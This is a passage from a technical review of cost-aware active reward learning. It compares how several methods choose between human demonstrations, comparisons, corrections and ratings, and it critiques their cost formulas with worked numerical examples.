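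The paper also claims to prove that stopping at this point is optimal. It argues that several questions together can't supply more information than the sum of what each would supply if asked now, so if every question costs more than it supplies, any group of them does too. This reasoning holds for questions fixed in advance, but it can fail when one answer determines which question is worth asking next.

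Suppose people fall into 16 equally common types. One question identifies a person's type, which gives 4 bits at a cost equivalent to 4.1 bits. Each type also has a follow-up question that gives 1 bit at a cost of 0.25. If the learner asks a follow-up before it knows the type, it expects only 0.2 bits, because the question is useful for only one type in 16. Every question therefore has a negative net value at the start, so under the rule the learner asks nothing. But asking the first question and then the right follow-up would give 5 bits at a cost of 4.35.

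### One demonstration, then comparisons

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, add demonstrations to this method. The learner collects demonstrations first, then asks for comparisons until the stopping rule applies, rather than choosing between the types by cost. They prove that this order provides at least as much information as the reverse, because the learner can choose its comparisons based on what it learned from the demonstrations. In simulations, the order made only a small difference.

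The demonstration itself made a much larger difference. With simulated users, the learner learned as much from one demonstration and 10 comparisons as from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a reaching task. One demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, so it would save time in all three tasks if it took less than 10 times as long as a comparison. In the reaching task, however, starting with three demonstrations gave worse results than starting with one, probably because good demonstrations were harder to produce there.

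Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They preferred the robot trained with both types, but didn't find that method significantly easier. Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for the program to generate each comparison, which adds up to about 11 minutes over 15 comparisons. The cost in the stopping rule didn't include this wait, even though a 45-second search for a better question can easily take more of a person's time than the question saves.

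### Four types with costs assigned by hand

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose between demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and two-level ratings. It calculates the information gain of all four from the same set of sampled paths, so it can compare them directly. The researchers assigned each type a cost, from 20 for a demonstration to 5 for a rating.

They describe the score as a ratio of information to cost, but the published formula divides by the logarithm of the cost:

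score = information gain / log(cost)

The logarithm makes expensive types look much cheaper than they would with ordinary division. This table shows how many bits each type has to supply to match one bit from a two-level rating:

| Feedback type | Assigned cost | Dividing by cost | Dividing by log(cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 4.0 bits | 1.9 bits |
| Correction | 15 | 3.0 bits | 1.7 bits |
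| Comparison | 10 | 2.0 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Two-level rating | 5 | 1.0 bit | 1.0 bit |

The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the size of the unit. Converting minutes to seconds multiplies every cost by 60, and a demonstration then needs only 1.2 bits to match the one-bit rating. A demonstration that supplies 1.5 bits would therefore rank below the rating in minutes but above it in seconds, even though the time each takes has not changed. A cost of 1 would make the formula divide by zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

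Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the method with a simulated oracle on four tasks, with 20 queries per run. When all types had equal costs, the learner in three tasks chose one demonstration and then almost only comparisons. Demonstrations weren't available in the fourth, so it chose 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. With the assigned costs, it chose more two-level ratings, sometimes at the start and sometimes later.

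On average across the tasks, the method learned more accurately than both learners limited to one feedback type and a learner that always took three demonstrations before asking for comparisons. Its advantage was clearest when every query had to start from the same position, because a second demonstration from there adds little new information.

The learner also had the best average accuracy for the cost spent, but the researchers measured that spending with the same assigned costs that the learner used to choose its queries. The result shows that the learner can economise on whatever cost it is given. It would save people time or effort only if the assigned costs matched the real burden on them.

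*INQUIRE* sets the cost of a demonstration at twice that of a comparison for all its tasks, including a landing task. That ratio may not match the time people need for the landing task. In a study of a similar task by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, who also worked on *INQUIRE*, people landing a simulated spacecraft took longer over comparisons than demonstrations.

### A translator that learns which help to request

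The methods above estimate what a query will teach before asking it. Kreutzer and Riezler (2019), in *Self-Regulated Interactive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, instead train a second model, called a regulator, on how much each kind of feedback has helped so far. The task is to adapt a translation system to a new kind of text. For each sentence, the regulator can request a full correction, ask for markings of the correct parts, let the system train on its own output or skip the sentence. The regulator's reward is:

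reward = improvement in translation quality / (cost + 1)

The cost of a correction is the number of characters that have to change, and the cost of a marking is the number of words to click. A program calculated both from reference translations, with no person involved. Training on the system's own output has a cost of zero, so 1 is added to the denominator to prevent division by zero.

In the paper's examples, one correction has a cost of 59 and one marking has a cost of 9. To get the same reward, the correction would have to improve quality 60 / 10 = 6 times as much as the marking, and 60 times as much as training on the system's own output, which has a cost of 0.

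The system that used only corrections improved by 0.6 BLEU points but needed 417,000 character edits. Regulated systems improved by 0.4 to 0.5 points at as little as 1/23 of that cost. The regulator therefore saves a lot of typing for someone willing to accept an improvement that is 0.1 to 0.2 points smaller.

Much of this saving came from using little human feedback. The regulators mostly picked the lowest-cost option, and Kreutzer and Riezler suggest that they may have set the cost of corrections too high and the cost of self-training too low. The regulator also didn't seem to reserve corrections for difficult sentences. It behaved much like a rule that picks the option with the best average reward 75% of the time and tries another at random otherwise.

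### Allowing for requests that nobody answers

People may ignore some requests, especially for feedback they dislike giving. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, include this in the score for each feedback type:

score = chance of a reply / (V × cost) + √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the person has given that type of feedback. The square root is a bonus for types the learner has rarely received. If V is equal for both types, a correction with a 50% chance of a reply and a cost of 10 scores 0.05 before the bonus, and an approval with a 90% chance of a reply and a cost of 6 scores 0.15.

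The paper calls V the information gain, but dividing by V gives a lower score to types that have supplied more information. The formula makes more sense if V is the learner's remaining error. The paper's definition supports that reading, since V measures the mismatch between the feedback and what the learner predicts after training on that feedback.

Anand and Saisubramanian tested the method on four simulated tasks in which a robot had to avoid side effects, such as breaking vases. It did about as well as or better than the alternatives, which included always asking for the lowest-cost type or the type most likely to get a reply. Most of the feedback was simulated, although an Atari game used recordings of human play and eye movements. The method requires knowing each person's costs and chances of replying in advance, and Anand and Saisubramanian leave user studies for future work.

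### Where the costs came from

None of these four methods used costs measured on people:

| Method | Source of costs | Variations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Bıyık and colleagues | Constant fitted to simulated learning curves | With and without a term for interpretability |
| Fitzgerald and colleagues | Assigned by hand | Equal costs for all types |
| Kreutzer and Riezler | Edits and clicks calculated from reference translations | Other values for the added 1, which they rejected |
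| Anand and Saisubramanian | Assumed model of the user, with no values reported | None reported |

All four formulas also depend on the size of the unit, unless someone adjusts their constants. If Kreutzer and Riezler had counted edits in hundreds, the correction in their example would cost 0.59 and would need only 1.6 times the improvement of zero-cost self-training, instead of 60 times. With Anand and Saisubramanian's formula, changing from minutes to seconds makes the first part of the score 60 times smaller but leaves the bonus unchanged, so cost would affect the learner's choices less and the learner would try more types. An ordinary ratio avoids this problem because changing the unit multiplies every score by the same number.

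Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' 2026 method uses an ordinary ratio and measured response times. Merker and colleagues also measured a human cost in 2026, by asking people to rate physical demand. The average rating was 3.8 among 12 people who answered comparisons and 31.7 among another 12 who corrected the arm by moving it. These ratings support treating physical demonstrations as more costly than comparisons, but not as eight times as costly, because a workload rating has no true zero.

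### A wrong cost can go unnoticed

Suppose a demonstration with the coffee arm supplies 2 bits in 30 seconds and a comparison supplies 0.5 bits in 10 seconds. Demonstrations have the higher rate, at 0.067 bits per second against 0.050 for comparisons. If the designer wrongly enters 60 seconds for a demonstration, the calculated rate drops to 0.033, and the learner selects only comparisons. Collecting 10 bits then takes 200 seconds instead of the 150 it would take with demonstrations.

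The learner can't discover this mistake by timing the person's answers, because it never asks for a demonstration. It would have to try every type occasionally, even those that look like bad choices, and replace the assumed time with the measured one. Anand and Saisubramanian's bonus makes the learner try neglected types, but their method doesn't update the costs afterwards.

### Switching between types takes effort

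None of the four formulas includes the effort of switching between feedback types, which may require a person to put down a controller, turn to a screen and remember a different set of instructions.

Suppose a demonstration takes 30 seconds, a comparison takes 10, and switching between the two takes 20. Three demonstrations followed by three comparisons take 140 seconds, including one switch. Alternating between them takes 220 seconds because there are five switches. Even if alternating supplied 10% more information in total, grouping the feedback by type would supply about 40% more information per second.

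Adding 20 seconds to the cost of any query that requires a switch doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the person has just given a demonstration, and another would supply 1 bit in 30 seconds, or 0.033 bits per second. A comparison would supply 0.5 bits in 30 seconds, including the switch, or 0.017 bits per second. A greedy learner therefore asks for another demonstration. But ten comparisons after one switch could supply 5 bits in 120 seconds, or 0.042 bits per second, if the later ones were as informative as the first, so a learner that planned ahead could choose to switch.

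Some methods limit switching for other reasons. Bıyık and colleagues collect all the demonstrations before the comparisons, so each person switches only once. In Anand and Saisubramanian's method, people give feedback on a batch of situations in one format.

The order in which a learner requests feedback types can also affect how much it gets from them. In Anand and Saisubramanian's box-pushing task, demonstrations worked better before corrections when the budget was small, but in their vase task demonstrations worked better after corrections. A greedy learner doesn't account for how its next request will affect the value of later ones.

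### When rough costs are good enough

A designer may not need precise costs if one feedback type has a much higher value per unit of cost than the others. In the driving task, one demonstration replaced 20 comparisons. If the designer assumes that a demonstration takes five times as long as a comparison and it really takes ten times as long, the learner is still right to ask for the demonstration first.

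Small errors in the assumed costs also lose the learner little when two types have similar rates. If a learner uses an ordinary ratio and the assumed ratio of the two costs is wrong by a factor of 1.2, the type it picks still has at least 1 / 1.2 = 83% of the best available rate. In the example with the coffee arm, the assumed cost of a demonstration was wrong by a factor of 2, and the learner lost a quarter of the best rate. This argument assumes that the estimates of information gain are right, but they depend on how reliable people are with each type, and *INQUIRE* assumes the same reliability for all four types.

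One feedback type's large advantage can also disappear during a session. The first demonstration may be worth 20 comparisons, but a second from the same starting position may add almost nothing. Rough cost estimates may therefore be enough to choose the first query but not to decide when to switch to another feedback type. How much a late switch matters depends on how quickly the gain from further demonstrations falls. If the gain falls steeply, even a large error in the cost estimate may delay the switch by only one query.
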